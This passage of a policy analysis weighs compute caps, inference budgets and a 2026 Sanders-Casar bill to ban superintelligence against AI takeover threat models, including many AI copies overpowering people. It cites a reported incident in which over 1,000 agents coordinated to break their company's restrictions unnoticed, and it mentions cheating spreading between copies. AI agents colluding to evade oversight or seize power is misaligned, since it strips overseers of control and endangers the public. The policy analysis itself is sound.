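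The claim that limits on chips or inference miss the target depends on where the danger lies. Leahy and Alfour think the worst risks come mostly from superintelligence. But if Karnofsky is right that enough copies of human-level AI could overpower people, such a limit addresses the danger directly. Leahy and Alfour also suggest that an international agreement include trade sanctions against countries that automate too much of their economy. Like a compute limit, these would restrict the total work done by AI, though without counting operations.

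A halt to construction is a crude way to limit inference. It freezes the number of data centres but doesn't restrict what they run, so companies could switch chips from training to inference. Capacity would also keep growing if the law let owners put newer chips into existing buildings. Forethought's essay adds that inference doesn't need one enormous site with its own power plant, so a government that controls only large projects would lose influence as inference grows.

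### What the Sanders and Casar bill limits

Sanders and Casar introduced a different bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules.

The bill's compute threshold applies to training. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the section-by-section summary defines the advanced systems covered by the pause as those trained on 10^25 or more operations. The EU AI Act uses the same figure, but the bill would require work on such systems to stop. Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the new department to develop or sell them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders's office published earlier in September, mentions no compute limit. The bill therefore appears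 to leave total inference unlimited.

The main training run of Moonshot's Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would fall below the threshold. A pause might also increase the number of copies. If the hypothetical company moved the 400,000 H100-equivalents it uses for training and experiments to serving customers, it would run about 950,000 copies instead of 550,000.

Another part of the bill could cut inference much more sharply than a budget would. It lists six traits that could lead to superintelligence and forbids anyone, including companies working internally, to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Another is the ability to hack into computers. According to Reason, the bill's sponsors have said that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research to build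 smarter AI. On that reading, the bill would forbid running any copies of the leading models.

The definition of superintelligence matters just as much for the danger from large numbers of AI copies. The one-page summary includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, whereas Stan describes the bill text as covering a system that beats people in most of them. Karnofsky's 300 million copies match remote workers without beating them, so they would fall under the first wording but perhaps not the second. The bill also bans systems able to disempower humanity. The 300 million copies might be able to do that together, though a single copy can't, so this ban might apply only if a court treated them as one system.

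*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, cites the Hugging Face incident, in which more than 1,000 ordinary OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A limit on total inference compute wouldn't have prevented this, because a thousand copies would fit easily under any cap that a large developer could accept.

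A ban works best against an AI that would be dangerous in a single copy, which is where a compute budget works worst. A narrowly defined ban places almost no burden on ordinary users, but it may take effect too late. The list of early warning traits solves this problem but makes the ban very burdensome. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees at several AI companies have endorsed the bill, but that it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports creating an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he rejects a permanent ban by one country.

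The bill directs the government to seek international agreements. Casar has also defended acting at home first, arguing that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### Protecting useful work under a total cap

Under a total cap, a copy that patches hospital software counts the same as one that writes spam. If a cap forces the hypothetical company to cut its inference from 550,000 H100-equivalents to 400,000 and the company cuts everything equally, it loses 27% each of its service to customers, its research agents and its safety monitors. Customers would probably lose more value than the company loses in revenue, because people buy AI services that they value at more than the price. Reason's *AI relies on data centers* (2026) makes this point against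 the moratorium.

A priority rule is safer than the usual exemptions from a compute limit. Under exemptions, every copy of a model that a company relabels as exempt adds to the total compute in use. A priority rule keeps that total fixed and sets who gets compute first, so false labels can change who gets it but can't add copies.

Lifland and colleagues suggest minimum shares for customers and published safety research, which could serve as such a rule if they applied to permitted inference instead of all compute. Shares of 70% and 25% would reserve 280,000 of the 400,000 H100-equivalents for customers and 100,000 for safety research, leaving 20,000 for everything else. Auditors would have to check that the customers were real, but nobody would have to judge their individual requests. A government could also hold back part of a national total for emergencies, such as a rush to repair newly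 discovered vulnerabilities.

Priority rules can protect useful work only if the cap is loose enough. Customers and monitors use 350,000 of the company's 550,000 H100-equivalents, or 64%. A cap can remove at most 36% of the company's copies without affecting customers or monitors, and those copies must all be research agents. A regulator that wanted only this reduction could limit research agents directly. A tenfold cut, which might help prevent a takeover that relies on having many copies, would leave 55,000 H100-equivalents, and no priority rule could then protect most customers.

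A total budget is therefore easiest to justify when the number of copies is itself the danger, whatever tasks the copies are given. The table compares a total budget with the narrower limits. "Safety case" there means a safety case that sets the permitted scale, and the entries assume that governments enforce each limit well.

| Harm | Training cap | Age limit on research models | Safety case | Halt to data centre construction | Superintelligence ban | Does a total inference budget add anything? |
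| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIs overpower people by numbers | Only if the model doesn't exist yet | Delays it | Yes, if assessors judge the model correctly | Slows growth in the country that adopts it | Depends on how the law defines a system | Yes: a ceiling on copies of existing models, even if assessors are wrong |
| A small group takes power | No | No | Only with independent assessors | No | Mostly not, if people give the orders | Yes, if it caps each actor and includes the government |
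| Automated research speeds up AI | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, through the list of warning traits | A little: it stops companies from replacing better models with more copies |
| Criminals attack at scale | No | No | Partly, for models that companies host | No | Partly, by banning models that can hack | Very little, and it may hurt defenders |
| Many copies fail at once | No | No | Yes | No | No | Very little: a limit for each model and job works better |
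| Cheating spreads between copies | No | No | Yes | No | No | Very little: a limit on connected copies works better |
| A model gains a dangerous new ability | Yes | Delays it | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
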